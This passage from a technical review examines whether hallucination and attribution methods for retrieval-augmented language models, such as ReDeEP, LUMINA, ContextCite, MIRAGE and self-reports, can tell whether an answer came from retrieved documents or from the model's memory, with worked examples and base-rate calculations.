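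$$E_t=\tfrac12\,\Big\|\sum_v P(v)\,\hat e_v-\sum_v Q(v)\,\hat e_v\Big\|^2$$

where *P* and *Q* are the probabilities with the real and the random documents, and $\hat e_v$ is the vector that represents word *v*, scaled to length 1. The program sums over only the 100 most probable words to save time.

Suppose only "Taiwan" and "Germany" matter and the cosine between their vectors is 0.5. The model gives "Taiwan" a probability of 0.9 with the altered passage and 0.1 with a random passage, so the score is (0.9 − 0.1)² × (1 − 0.5) = 0.32. With the original passage, the model gives "Germany" 0.95, but it gives 0.90 without the passage because it can answer from memory, so the score is about 0.001.

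So a low score from swapping documents, like one from removing a passage, doesn't show that the model left the passage unused. Similarly, once the model has written "Mary", the reply so far may be enough to predict "Shelley", so the second word gets a low context score even if both words came from the passage.

The memory score tracks how late the model settles on its next word:

$$I_t=\frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L-1}\ell\,\big(1-\min\{p_\ell/p_L,\,1\}\big)}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L-1}\ell/H_\ell}$$

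Here $p_\ell$ is the probability that the logit lens gives at layer ℓ to the word the model finally prefers, and $p_L$ is that word's final probability. $H_\ell$ is the entropy at layer ℓ, which measures how widely the probability is spread over different words. If the final probability is 0.8 and the probability at layer 30 is 0.2, that layer adds 30 × 0.75 = 22.5 to the numerator. If the probability at layer 30 is 0.6, the layer adds 7.5. The hallucination score of a token is half the difference *I* − *E*.

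An answer that emerges only in the late layers is weak evidence of memory, because the copied answer in Minder and colleagues' experiment also emerged only there. The research on ATLAS raises a similar doubt about ReDeEP's memory score, because it found that feed-forward layers helped pass on a copied word.

### Does LUMINA's score track the source?

Yeh and colleagues tested their two scores on four predictions:

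- The context score should be higher with documents than without.
- It should be higher for summaries than for answers to questions.
- The memory score should be higher without documents than with them.
- It should be higher for data-to-text replies than for summaries.

All four predictions held in all four models. The third, that the memory score is higher without documents, comes closest to testing the source of an answer, since a model without documents has only its weights. But each test used more than 65,000 tokens, enough to make even a modest difference statistically significant. The largest *t*-statistic for this prediction, 109, corresponds to a difference of at most 0.43 standard deviations. If the differences follow a bell curve, the memory score would be higher without documents for about two tokens in three, which is far from enough to identify the source of one answer.

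The table shows AUROC on RAGTruth and on HalluRAG, a set of questions that GPT-4o wrote from Wikipedia sentences. The last column is a simple measure of the model's uncertainty, adjusted for reply length.

| Model | LUMINA, RAGTruth | ReDeEP, RAGTruth | LUMINA, HalluRAG | ReDeEP, HalluRAG | Uncertainty, HalluRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.765 | 0.727 | 0.915 | 0.677 | 0.910 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.857 | 0.806 | 0.917 | 0.765 | 0.783 |
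| Llama-3-8B | 0.745 | 0.750 | no data | no data | no data |
| Mistral-7B | 0.769 | 0.762 | 0.990 | 0.787 | 0.919 |

The strong results on HalluRAG seem to come from very few answers. The published precision and recall figures are consistent with test sets of 79 answers per model, with 20 hallucinations for Llama-2-7B, 12 for Llama-2-13B and 10 for Mistral-7B. With only ten hallucinations, changing one or two labels could noticeably shift an AUROC of 0.990.

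The RAGTruth figures combine the three tasks, as ReDeEP's did. The researchers' second and fourth predictions are that LUMINA's scores differ between tasks, and the memory score is higher for data-to-text replies, the task with the most hallucinations. Some of LUMINA's AUROC may therefore come from differences between tasks. Yeh and colleagues noticed part of this problem when GPT-5 sorted 50 missed hallucinations by cause and attributed 64 percent to the generally low scores of summaries, in which one false statement appears among many supported ones. They recommend evaluating each task separately.

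### Scores from a model that did not write the answer

Yeh and colleagues also had one model score another model's replies. Llama-2-7B scored Llama-3-8B's replies about as well as Llama-3-8B did, or better. Llama-2-7B also gave stable results on replies from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose activations outsiders can't read.

In *InterpDetect*, Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a detector on this idea. They had Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion weights, answer questions about the financial reports of large American companies. For each sentence of a reply, they computed ReDeEP's context score for each of the model's 448 heads and its memory score for each of the 28 layers. They removed redundant scores, keeping 341 of the 476, and trained a classifier on these scores for about 7,800 sentences, labeled using a hallucination detector and two language models as judges. They counted a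 reply as a hallucination if the classifier flagged any of its sentences.

The classifier then classified replies by OpenAI's larger GPT-4.1 mini. Qwen3-0.6B processed each reply together with its documents, and the classifier used scores computed from Qwen3-0.6B's activations. The table gives *F1*, which combines precision (the share of flagged replies that were bad) and recall (the share of bad replies that the detector flagged).

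| Detector | Replies by Qwen3-0.6B | Replies by GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| InterpDetect | 74.7 | 75.4 |
| GPT-5, asked whether the documents support the reply | 84.4 | 76.9 |
| RAGAS, with GPT-4.1 | 77.7 | 76.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, asked the same as GPT-5 | 31.5 | 44.8 |

The small model's activations were thus far more informative than its stated verdict. But InterpDetect got its score on GPT-4.1 mini's replies by flagging many of them. It caught 94 percent of the bad replies, but 37 percent of its warnings were wrong. Tan and colleagues didn't report how a rule that flags every reply would have done, and they tested only one larger model. They also found no link in Qwen3-0.6B between an attention head's tendency to copy and its connection to hallucinations, although ReDeEP had found one in Llama-2-7B.

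Tan and colleagues justify the method by assuming that a reply grounded in documents should rely more on context than on memory, whichever model wrote it, so any model's internal signals can be used. This assumption makes sense for judging whether a reply fits its documents, but it can't work for identifying the reply's source. If one model copied "Germany" from the original passage and another wrote it from memory, Qwen3-0.6B would receive the same text and produce the same scores.

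A score from an outside model therefore measures a relation between texts, as a check for support does, and how well the outside model could have predicted the reply. It may still be weak evidence of memory use, because models trained on similar text know many of the same facts. If Qwen3-0.6B could have produced an answer without the documents, GPT-4.1 mini probably could have too. But this only shows that GPT-4.1 mini could have answered from memory, not that it did. The probes trained on Wikipedia passages had the same limit.

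Scores from the model that wrote the answer can, in principle, contain more information than another model's scores, because they come from the computation that produced the answer. The comparison between Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B suggests that this extra information contributes little to detecting unsupported statements. If detection depended mainly on a signal of whether the answer came from the documents or from memory, replacing the model should have lowered the results more.

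### Training the detector into the model

Many datasets include questions that a model can answer from memory. To avoid this, Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026), in *RAGognizer*, took facts from Wikipedia whose references were dated after May 23, 2024, too late for the models they studied to have learned them. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote questions about these facts. Half of the prompts contained the passage with the answer, and half contained only similar passages without it. Four models with seven or eight billion parameters produced 18,492 replies, and Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the unsupported words. One person checked 100 of these labels and found them mostly correct.

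In ReDeEP and LUMINA, the model stays as it is. RAGognizer changes it by adding a small neural network to a middle layer that predicts, for each token, whether it is unsupported. Training adjusts the model's text prediction and the detector together by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{text}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{detect}}$$

where the first term penalizes poor predictions of the next token, the second penalizes wrong hallucination labels, and λ = 1 weighs them equally. The training also changed how the models answered. In Llama-2-7B, the share of replies with a hallucination fell from 57 to 13 percent, and the share of questions that it declined rose from 23 to 45 percent. In Qwen3-4B, which rarely hallucinated to begin with, the share fell from 5.6 to 3.6 percent.

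Training changes the activations that the detector reads, so the detector's accuracy doesn't show what an unmodified model's activations contain. In Llama-2-7B, a classifier on the middle layer detected unsupported words with an AUROC of 0.789 before the training and 0.896 after.

Ridder and colleagues then tested the detector on questions from a dataset that Xie and colleagues built to study conflicts. They assumed the models knew the answers because the facts came from popular Wikipedia articles. The table gives the AUROC for whole replies.

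| Detector | Passage agrees with memory | Passage conflicts with memory | No passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGognizer | 0.961 | 0.938 | 0.693 |
| MiniCheck-7B, which reads only the text | 0.981 | 0.954 | 0.685 |
| A probe trained on the model's own knowledge | 0.974 | 0.851 | 0.723 |

When the input includes a passage, a detector can compare the reply with it. MiniCheck-7B, which reads no activations, did this slightly better than RAGognizer. Every detector did much worse without a passage. All the replies in the last column come from memory, so the figures there can't measure how well a method detects an answer's source and can only reflect how well it separates good answers from bad ones.

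RAGognizer's AUROC of 0.961 when the passage agrees with memory also doesn't show that it can tell where an answer came from, because a supported answer may have come from either.

### Detecting errors and detecting sources

All four methods learn from or are graded on labels for unsupported statements. For example, in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026), annotators labeled each sentence as supported, contradicted, not mentioned, or supplementary. Contradicted and unmentioned sentences count as hallucinations. These labels don't record where the model got each sentence.

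Suppose an airline's page gives a refund window of 30 days. The two kinds of detector should respond differently to the chatbot's replies:

| Reply, and how it arose | Detector of unsupported answers | Detector of the source |
|---|---|---|
| "30 days", read on the page | Accept | Documents |
| "30 days", recalled from training | Accept | Memory |
| "90 days", recalled from training | Flag | Memory |
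| "13 days", misread from the page | Flag | Documents |

An operator who treats every flag as a sign of memory will be right in the first and third rows and wrong in the second and fourth. The second row may be common, since the models Brink and colleagues tested could recall roughly half of the names in their passages. The fourth may be too, since ReDeEP found that Llama-2-7B had usually attended to the right text when it made an error.

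The grading can also penalize a detector for correctly identifying where an answer came from. In LUMINA's error analysis, GPT-5 attributed 24 percent of the false alarms to poor documents. In such cases, the answering model sometimes used its own knowledge or said that it couldn't answer. LUMINA gave these replies a high memory score and a low context score, which was probably right when the model had used its own knowledge. But the human annotators had accepted the replies, so LUMINA's scores counted as errors.

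One comparison in ReDeEP comes close to testing whether the scores reflect an answer's source. Truthful replies to questions that Llama-2-7B could also answer without documents had higher context scores and lower memory scores than hallucinations. But those replies could have come from either the documents or memory, so the comparison again separates truthful replies from hallucinations. Testing whether the scores respond to the source would require comparing truthful replies that the model could have recalled with truthful replies that it could only have read in the documents.

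The internal scores have little advantage over reading the text for an operator who only wants to catch unsupported statements. Chen, Padmanabhan and their co-authors found that asking a language model to judge the reply was competitive with specialized detectors on RAG data, although every method left much room for improvement. They also found that errors models make on their own are much harder to detect than errors they were told to make. A fine-tuned classifier had an F1 of 99.6 percent on a collection of requested hallucinations, but only 66 to 69 percent on two collections of natural errors, one of them RAGTruth.

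## Can tracing an answer to passages show that it used none of them?

Other methods start from the finished answer and look for the passages that caused it. If they find none, the answer may have come from memory. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect that when a model writes a statement from what it learned in training, their tracing method, ContextCite, will not attribute the statement to any part of the context. An operator could then treat an empty result as a warning that the model ignored its documents.

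But as the war example showed, removing a document that agrees with the model's memory changes little, even if the model got the answer from that document. An empty result is a useful warning only if an operator can rule out this case.

### Comparing the model with and without its documents

In *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation*, Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues (2023) introduced PECoRe, a method for finding which words of a generated text depend on the context. They tested it on translation, where the preceding sentences often determine the right word. French, for example, has two words for "they", the feminine "elles" and the default "ils". Translating a question about whether some people were at the hotel, a model wrote "ils" when it saw only the question and "elles" when it also saw the sentences before it.

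PECoRe has two steps:

1. Let the model write its text with the context in the input. Then remove the context, take the model through the same text again, and compare its next-token probabilities with those from the first run. Keep the tokens at which they shifted most.
2. For each of these tokens, compute gradients, which measure how strongly a tiny change to each part of the context would change the prediction. The parts with the largest gradients are the source.

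One of the best measures of the shift was the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*, which compares the probabilities of every token *v* in the vocabulary:

$$m_i=\sum_v P_{\mathrm{ctx}}(v)\,\ln\frac{P_{\mathrm{ctx}}(v)}{P_{\mathrm{no}}(v)}$$

Here $m_i$ is the score of the *i*-th token, and $P_{\mathrm{ctx}}$ and $P_{\mathrm{no}}$ are the model's probabilities with and without the context. The score is 0 if the two runs agree exactly, and it has no upper limit. Its unit, with natural logarithms, is the *nat*. PECoRe keeps a token if its score is at least one standard deviation above the average for the same text:

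$$m_i\ge\bar m+\sigma_m$$

A token below this threshold gets no source.

Sarti and colleagues tested the method on 650 English-French translations in which people had marked the words that depend on context. Measures based only on the probability of the chosen word did well on sentences that the model translated correctly only with the context, but less well on the full test sets, which include many words that the model got right without it. The larger of their two English-French models chose the right pronoun in 83 percent of examples from film subtitles, but it needed the context for only 58 percent. For nouns with several possible translations, the figures were 38 and 10 percent.

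Sarti and colleagues thought the model was unlikely to have relied on context for words it could get right without it, and concentrated on the others. But if the earlier sentences are about men, a model that writes the French pronoun "ils" may have used those sentences or may have defaulted to the masculine. In either case, adding the context hardly changes the probabilities.

The method is more informative when the context changes the output. One model translated the rugby score "26-00" as "26:00". PECoRe traced the colon to the time "10:00" in the preceding sentences.

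### From translations to retrieved documents

Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, adapted PECoRe to answers based on retrieved documents and called the result MIRAGE. The first step still uses the KL divergence. The second gives each token $c_j$ of the documents a score for its influence on the answer token $y_i$:

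$$a_j=\big\|\nabla_{c_j}\big(p(y_i)-p(y_i')\big)\big\|_2$$

where $y_i'$ is the token that the model would have preferred without the documents. Both probabilities come from the run with the documents. MIRAGE takes either the three highest-scoring tokens or the top 5 percent and cites the documents that contain them.

The tests of MIRAGE measure whether documents support an answer, so they don't show whether a sentence without a source came from memory. On short answers in five languages, MIRAGE agreed with human judges 83.4 percent of the time about which documents supported an answer. Agreement rose to 86.7 percent with a threshold fitted to 142 labeled examples. A model with 11 billion weights, trained to check whether one text implies another, reached 84.2 percent using machine translation. On longer answers by the 7-billion-weight model Zephyr, MIRAGE's citations had an F1 of 45.6, compared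 with 30.6 for the citations Zephyr wrote itself.

In one difficult case, a user asked how a library bar code sets off the alarm when nobody has checked the book out. Zephyr answered, among other things, that entering a code on the keypad prevents false alarms. According to one retrieved document, entering a code stops the siren after someone has set it off by accident. Zephyr cited this document for its statement, and the separate checking model also attributed the statement to it, but MIRAGE returned no source.

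Qi and colleagues count MIRAGE's empty result as a success because the document describes stopping an alarm, not preventing one. But the document's lack of support for the sentence doesn't explain why MIRAGE found nothing. If Zephyr had misread the document, the document would still have caused the sentence, and a causal method should have detected that. The sentence may have come from memory, but nobody checked. When Zephyr answered again with a different random seed, it wrote that a person can cancel the alarm with a password, and MIRAGE cited the document.

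The threshold can also exclude every token when the documents did affect the answer, because it is calculated from the scores of all the answer's tokens. Suppose a three-token answer has scores of 2.4, 2.4 and 0.1, so the documents strongly affected two tokens. The average is 1.63 and the standard deviation 1.08, so the threshold, their sum, is 2.72 and no token passes. If the scores are 0.001, 0.001 and 0.010, the threshold is about 0.008 and the last token passes, although the documents changed almost nothing. A fixed threshold avoids this problem, but Qi and colleagues fitted theirs to judgments of support. A threshold for detecting memory would have to be fitted to answers whose source is known.

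The second step has a related weakness. If the model would have written the same token without the documents, $y_i'$ and $y_i$ are the same, so the difference in the formula is always zero, and so are all the gradients. PECoRe's version avoids this by subtracting the token's probability in the run without context.

### Why a small shift has two explanations

The KL divergence can distinguish some cases but not others, as the question about the First World War shows. Suppose the only possible answers are "Germany" and "Taiwan", and the model gives them probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 when it has no passage.

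| Passage and behavior | "Germany" | "Taiwan" | KL divergence from the closed-book run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered to "Taiwan", and the model follows it | 0.10 | 0.90 | 2.38 |
| Altered to "Taiwan", and the model ignores it | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Original, which agrees with the model's memory | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The value in the first row is 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.95) + 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.05), or 2.38 nats. Any reasonable fixed threshold would separate it from the other two. But no threshold separates the second and third rows, because the probabilities barely change whether the model ignores the passage or the passage agrees with the model's memory.

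In the second row, comparing the answer with the passage resolves the ambiguity, because the passage no longer contains "Germany". In the third row, either the passage or the weights would have produced "Germany" on its own. The same small shift could appear whether the model copied the name or recalled it, and the probe of Brink and colleagues couldn't settle such cases either.

Another test is to alter the document and ask again. The operator replaces "Germany" with "Taiwan" in the original passage and compares the two runs. If the model follows the passage, its probabilities move from (0.99, 0.01) to (0.10, 0.90), a divergence of 2.22 nats. If it relies on its memory, they move only to (0.90, 0.10), a divergence of 0.07 nats. An airline could similarly change 90 days to 45 in a test copy of its refund page and check whether the chatbot's reply changes.

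This applies the substitution method to a single answer and has the same limit, since a model may treat an altered passage differently from the original. But if the reply changes to 45 days, the airline knows that the chatbot will follow an update to the page, which is usually what it needs to know.

### Deleting random sentences

ContextCite removes parts of the context instead of all of it:

1. Split the context into sentences.
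2. Delete a random selection of them, so that each sentence has an even chance of remaining.
3. Compute the probability that the model gives to its original answer with the shortened context.
4. Repeat at least 32 times with different selections, then fit a linear model that predicts this probability from the sentences that remained.

The linear model works with the logarithm of the odds, because a probability can't go below 0 or above 1:

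$$\ln\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)}\approx b+\sum_j w_jv_j$$

Here $f(v)$ is the probability of the original answer, and $v_j$ is 1 if sentence *j* remained and 0 if not. The weight $w_j$ is the sentence's score, and *b* estimates the log-odds with every sentence deleted. The fitting procedure, called LASSO, minimizes

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\ln\frac{f(v_i)}{1-f(v_i)}-b-\sum_j w_jv_{ij}\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_j|w_j|$$

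over *n* random selections. The last term penalizes weights and sets many of the small ones to exactly zero. This makes sense because a few sentences usually account for a statement, and it let Cohen-Wang and colleagues analyze a context of 98 sentences with only 32 deletions.

ContextCite's weights predicted the effect of deleting sentences better than attention, gradients or similarity of meaning did. ContextCite also ranked a planted malicious instruction as the most influential sentence in more than 95 percent of successful attacks. In one exception, a model refused to summarize an article about Tupper Lake in New York, and ContextCite ranked the planted text below a sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire. The model also refused without the planted text, so ContextCite had probably found the real cause.

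In the war example, if we treat the passage as a single sentence and leave out the penalty, the weights are:

- 5.14 for "Taiwan" when the model follows the altered passage, since the probability rises from 0.05 to 0.90.
- −0.75 for "Germany" when the model ignores the altered passage, since the probability falls from 0.95 to 0.90.
- 1.65 for "Germany" with the original passage, since the probability rises from 0.95 to 0.99.

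ContextCite therefore separates the two cases that have the same KL divergence, because the sign of the weight shows whether the passage made the answer more or less likely. Reading the passage would usually show that too. The weight doesn't show whether the model used the passage. If the closed-book probability were already 0.99, the weight for the original passage would be zero whether the model had copied the name or recalled it.

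A weight near zero means that deleting the sentence hardly changes the probability of the answer. The sentence may be irrelevant, or it may repeat something the model learned in training. If all the weights are near zero and *b* is high, the model could have answered without the context, but it may still have used it.

Random deletion can deal with two sufficient causes of an answer if both are in the context. Suppose two passages state a fact that the model doesn't know, and the probability of the right answer is 0.95 with either passage and 0.05 with neither. Deleting only one of them leaves the probability at 0.95, so a method that deletes one passage at a time would give both a score of zero. ContextCite deletes both in about a quarter of its runs and gives each a weight of about 2.94. But if the second cause is the model's memory, no run can delete it, so the probability stays at 0.95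 in every run and the passage gets a weight of zero.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated the weights by how well they predict the effect of deleting sentences. By that standard, a zero is correct for a passage that repeats what the model remembers, so their evaluation could not reveal this limit.

### A test with facts trained into the weights

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested whether tracing scores can separate memory from context when researchers control what the model has memorized. They fine-tuned three open models with 8 to 32 billion weights on a collection of cybersecurity texts. For this test, they kept only multiple-choice questions that the fine-tuned model answered correctly without documents and the original model got wrong. Each question came with six passages, three from the fine-tuning texts and three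 from other texts.

They tested ContextCite and three related methods. AttriBoT is a faster approximation of deleting each passage in turn, TracLLM searches long contexts for influential passages, and TokenShapley scores individual tokens using the model's hidden states. The researchers added a rule to each method to turn its scores into labels. If a passage had little effect on the answer, the rule treated its content as already in the model's weights.

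The labels were correct about half the time, which is what guessing would give. The best result was 52 percent, for TokenShapley on Llama 3 8B. Choosing a different cutoff wouldn't have helped, because the AUROC of the scores was also close to 0.5.

After fine-tuning, ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM, which all measure the answer's probability, gave lower scores, as the war example would predict. TokenShapley's scores changed only slightly. The ranking of passages also changed. Agreement between the original and fine-tuned models' rankings was 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical rankings. If the fine-tuned model no longer needs a passage, a score that measures the passage's causal effect should fall, although Trinh and colleagues treat the instability of the scores and rankings as a fault.

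Another problem is that the test's labels record whether a passage was among the fine-tuning texts, not whether the model used the passage or its memory. The model could have read a familiar passage in the context, and the correct label would still have been "weights". An unfamiliar passage could get a low score because it was useless for the question, and the rule would have counted that score as a sign of memory. GPT-4o also rewrote the six passages into one continuous document, which may have blurred the boundaries between them. The 52 percent result therefore doesn't measure how well the methods would recognize an answer known to have come from memory. It does show that a low score alone isn't enough to identify its cause.

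*The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) describes a detector of memory use with a similar limit. The detector compares a model's internal activity on documents from its training data with its activity on documents it has never seen, and finds differences on average. According to the paper's appendix, these differences don't establish which source produced any single answer, because a model can still read a familiar document from its input. The paper calls for labels from experiments that force the model to use one source.

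### Citations that the model writes itself

Many RAG systems rely on the model's own citations, which need no extra runs. Wallat and colleagues argue that a faithful model answering from memory should name itself as the source or leave out the citation. A missing citation would then mean the same as an empty trace.

Models also leave out citations for other reasons. When Qi and colleagues prompted two 7-billion-weight models to cite their documents, Zephyr left 54.5 percent of its sentences without a citation and Llama 2 left 62.4 percent. In another part of the library answer, Zephyr correctly explained that staff "desensitize" a book at checkout so that it doesn't trigger the alarm. It cited nothing, although one of its documents contained this explanation and MIRAGE traced the sentence to that document.

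A citation that is present can mislead too. If a system adds its citations after the answer is finished, they can't reflect how the model arrived at it. Wallat and colleagues therefore tested a model that writes citations as part of its answer, Cohere's Command R+, which has 104 billion weights and special training for the purpose. The experiment had four steps:

1. The model answers a question from Natural Questions using five Wikipedia passages, and cites them.
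2. The researchers take a cited phrase from the answer, usually two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin", and append it to a different passage.
3. The model answers the same question again with the changed passage in its input.
4. The researchers count how often the model now cites the changed passage for that phrase.

| Passage that received the phrase | Questions | Changed passage cited |
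|---|---|---|
| A random passage | 1,344 | 12% |
| A passage that the model had judged relevant but had not cited | 702 | 57% |
| A passage that the model had cited for something else | 829 | 55% |

The percentages cover only the 63 to 70 percent of cases in which the phrase reappeared in the second answer. A few words without any statement around them don't support a claim, so Wallat and colleagues take these citations as evidence that the model matched words after settling on its answer.

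The 57 percent in the paper's abstract is the rate for one kind of doctored passage, not the share of unfaithful citations in ordinary answers. Some of the relevant passages may have supported the claim before the researchers changed them, since the model had judged them useful for the question. Wallat and colleagues don't describe having the model answer twice with nothing changed, so part of the effect may be normal variation between runs.

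This experiment, like the later one by Khan and Bhuyan, can't show that an answer came from memory, because a model could read the answer in the right passage and then choose its citation by looking for matching words.

### Asking the model where its answer came from

In *Context or Knowledge* (2026), Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues asked models directly. They gave four open models with 7 to 32 billion weights a one-sentence document and a simple question, such as what the capital of France is. After the answer, they asked whether it had come from the document ("context") or from the model's own knowledge ("knowledge"). The models usually gave the expected reports:

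| Document | Answer | Report |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris. | Paris | Context |
| The capital of France is Tokyo. | Tokyo | Context |
| The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Paris | Knowledge |
| Snow melted slowly on the hills. | Paris | Knowledge |

The researchers wanted to know how the model arrives at such a report. It might reread the document when asked about the source, or it might rely on information it stored while answering. To find out, they edited the model's *cache*, the stored vectors for earlier tokens that attention reads when the model processes later ones. They made the edits after the model had answered and before it was asked about the source.

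Removing the document from the cache, or replacing it with another, never changed a report. The model still reported "knowledge" when the researchers swapped in a document that stated its remembered answer. They then took two runs that had both answered "Paris", one with a supporting document and one without, and copied the cache for the question and answer from one run into the other. The report changed to match the copied cache in every case, although the visible text stayed the same.

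The report therefore depends on a trace of how the model processed the question and answer, not on a fresh look at the document. This may give it an advantage over a check for support, which depends only on the text. The trace is also connected with which source the model uses. The researchers found a direction in the cache that separated runs with supporting documents from runs with irrelevant ones, and pushed the models along it as they answered. In the two smaller models, this switched 51 and 71 percent of answers from the document to memory, and 73 and 85 percent from memory to the document, even though the instructions favored the original source.

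But the trace may only show that the document contained the answer, and Afendulev and colleagues leave open whether it also shows that the model used the document. Their main experiments can't settle this because they kept only runs in which the model gave the expected answer and report. When the document named Tokyo, the expected answer was always "Tokyo", so they excluded any run in which the model read the sentence and still answered "Paris" from memory. An operator would most want a truthful report in that case. When the document named Paris, the expected report was "context", although the models also knew the capital and nobody could verify which source they had used.

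## How well would a warning work on ordinary questions?

In a conflict experiment, the researcher knows that the document and the model's memory disagree. An operator's chatbot gets unprepared questions, and on many of them the two sources agree. *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* (2026) measured how well three models (GPT-5, a Gemini and a Claude) answered standard RAG benchmarks without any documents. The models got 31 to 78 percent of the questions right, depending on the model and the benchmark. On those questions, the model doesn't need a document to give the right answer. On others, the search may return documents that lack the answer, and the model may reply anyway.

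### What models add when nothing conflicts

Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2024), in *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models*, studied open-ended replies in which the supplied text and the model's memory mostly agreed. They had GPT-4o break 200 Wikipedia articles into sentences with one fact each. They then gave nine models between 2 and 50 of these sentences on a topic, with the request "With this information, tell me about" that topic. Given four sentences on the Boeing 717, GPT-4o repeated their contents and added that the plane can carry up to 117 passengers.

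The researchers split each reply into single facts and used software to score whether the context implied each one. They labeled facts that scored above 0.5 "contextual" and the rest "parametric". On average, the models' replies were 33 percent parametric with 50 sentences of context and 44 percent parametric with 10. When they tested the instruction "Using the provided context only" on 20 topics, the parametric share almost disappeared.

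These labels show whether the context supports a fact, not where the model got it. Tao and colleagues chose Wikipedia because the models had probably trained on it, so a model could have recalled that the Boeing 717 has two engines even though the context also stated it. A fact that the model misread in the context would be labeled parametric. The 33 percent is the share of facts that the context doesn't support, and the share that came from memory is probably higher.

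In *A Tale of Trust and Accuracy*, Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues (2024) counted correct answers that no document contained. They gave small open models up to ten Wikipedia passages per question and told them to extract the answer, or to reply "NO-RES" if no passage had it. When given a single passage that lacked the answer, the chat version of Llama 2 7B replied "NO-RES" only 30 percent of the time.

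Their tables also give a minimum for correct answers from memory. On TriviaQA with one passage, the base version of Llama 2 7B answered 55.85 percent of the questions correctly, but the passage contained the answer for only 39.15 percent. The model therefore answered at least 16.7 percent of all questions correctly when the passage lacked the answer. That is 27 percent of the questions whose passage lacked the answer, and the same calculation gives 32 percent for Mistral 7B. The check for whether a passage contained the answer probably missed some answers given in other words, which would lower these figures. The calculation gives no minimum on Natural Questions, because Llama 2 7B was right less often than its passage contained the answer.

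The larger models of 2024 also answered questions when the retrieved context was insufficient. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if a reader could get a plausible answer to the question from it. Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 answered correctly 35 to 62 percent of the time when the context was insufficient. Some of these correct answers were to questions that the models had failed without documents. The incomplete passages had apparently helped, so neither the documents nor the models' memory alone explains those answers.

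Sometimes neither the documents nor the model's memory contains the answer. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) wrote 300 questions about things added to the video game Minecraft after March 2025, and let 27 models search only older pages of the game's wiki. One question asked how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The answer is 4. Llama 3.3 70B, without any search, said 8, and a detector that must choose between "documents" and "memory" has no correct label for that answer. Qwen3 32B, which had searched, said the item didn't exist and gave 0. Gemma 4 31B admitted that its passages didn't contain the answer. Thakur and colleagues found that one round of search made models significantly more likely to admit this in 38 of 40 configurations. Letting a model ask for up to two more rounds made the admission significantly less likely in 30 of the 40, while accuracy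 on answerable questions hardly changed (68.5 to 69.3 percent).

*Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) is closer to everyday use. It describes a mobile assistant that uses a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, to answer students' questions about policies from retrieved documents. Human raters scored how well the documents supported its replies, and the average was 1.63 out of 2. This suggests most replies had at least partial support, but again it doesn't measure whether they came from the documents or from the model's memory. None of these studies measures how often a chatbot in daily use answers from memory, which largely determines how useful a warning would be.

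### Rare events and false alarms

Suppose that 50 of a chatbot's 1,000 answers ignored the documents. A detector catches 80 percent of these and wrongly flags 20 percent of the other 950 answers. It produces 40 correct warnings and 190 false ones, so only 17 percent of its warnings are right. In general, the share of warnings that are right is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}$$

where π is the *base rate*, the share of all answers that ignored the documents. The detector catches a share *t* of those answers and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others. The same detector would do very differently in systems with other base rates:

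| Answers of 1,000 that ignored the documents | Correct warnings | False warnings | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 198 | 4% |
| 50 | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| 200 | 160 | 160 | 50% |
| 500 | 400 | 100 | 80% |

A detector that does well on a test set with equal numbers of answers from documents and answers from memory may be almost useless to an operator whose chatbot rarely ignores its documents.

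The operator can raise the threshold so that the detector flags only the highest scores. To show the effect, assume that the scores of the two groups of answers follow bell curves of equal width. The detector in the example then has an AUROC of 0.88, which is better than ReDeEP or LUMINA achieved on RAGTruth. With 50 bad answers in 1,000, its results depend on the threshold as follows:

| Good answers wrongly flagged | Bad answers caught, of 50 | False warnings | Share of warnings that are right |
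|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48 | 475 | 9% |
| 20% | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| 5% | 26 | 48 | 35% |
| 2% | 18 | 19 | 49% |

If the detector is made strict enough that half its warnings are right, it misses 32 of the 50 bad answers. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after a warning. A staff member who has to read every flagged reply will soon stop trusting a detector whose warnings are wrong five times out of six, but an automatic second check can tolerate many false alarms.

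Sorting the questions first may help more than moving the threshold. Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro judge from the question and the documents alone whether the context was sufficient, and it was right on 93 percent of 115 difficult examples. Suppose the documents are insufficient for 100 of the 1,000 questions, and these 100 account for 40 of the 50 bad answers. The same detector, which flags 80 percent of bad answers and 20 percent of good ones, then gives 32 correct and 12 false warnings in this group, so 73 percent of the warnings are right. For the other 900 questions, it gives 8 correct and 178 false warnings, so only 4 percent are right. An operator could act on the first set of warnings and ignore the second, but would then miss answers the model gave from memory to questions that the documents did cover.

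### A second model as judge

Many operators skip internal signals and ask another language model whether the documents support the reply. This needs no access to the answering model's weights, but the second model may also rely on its own memory instead of the documents.

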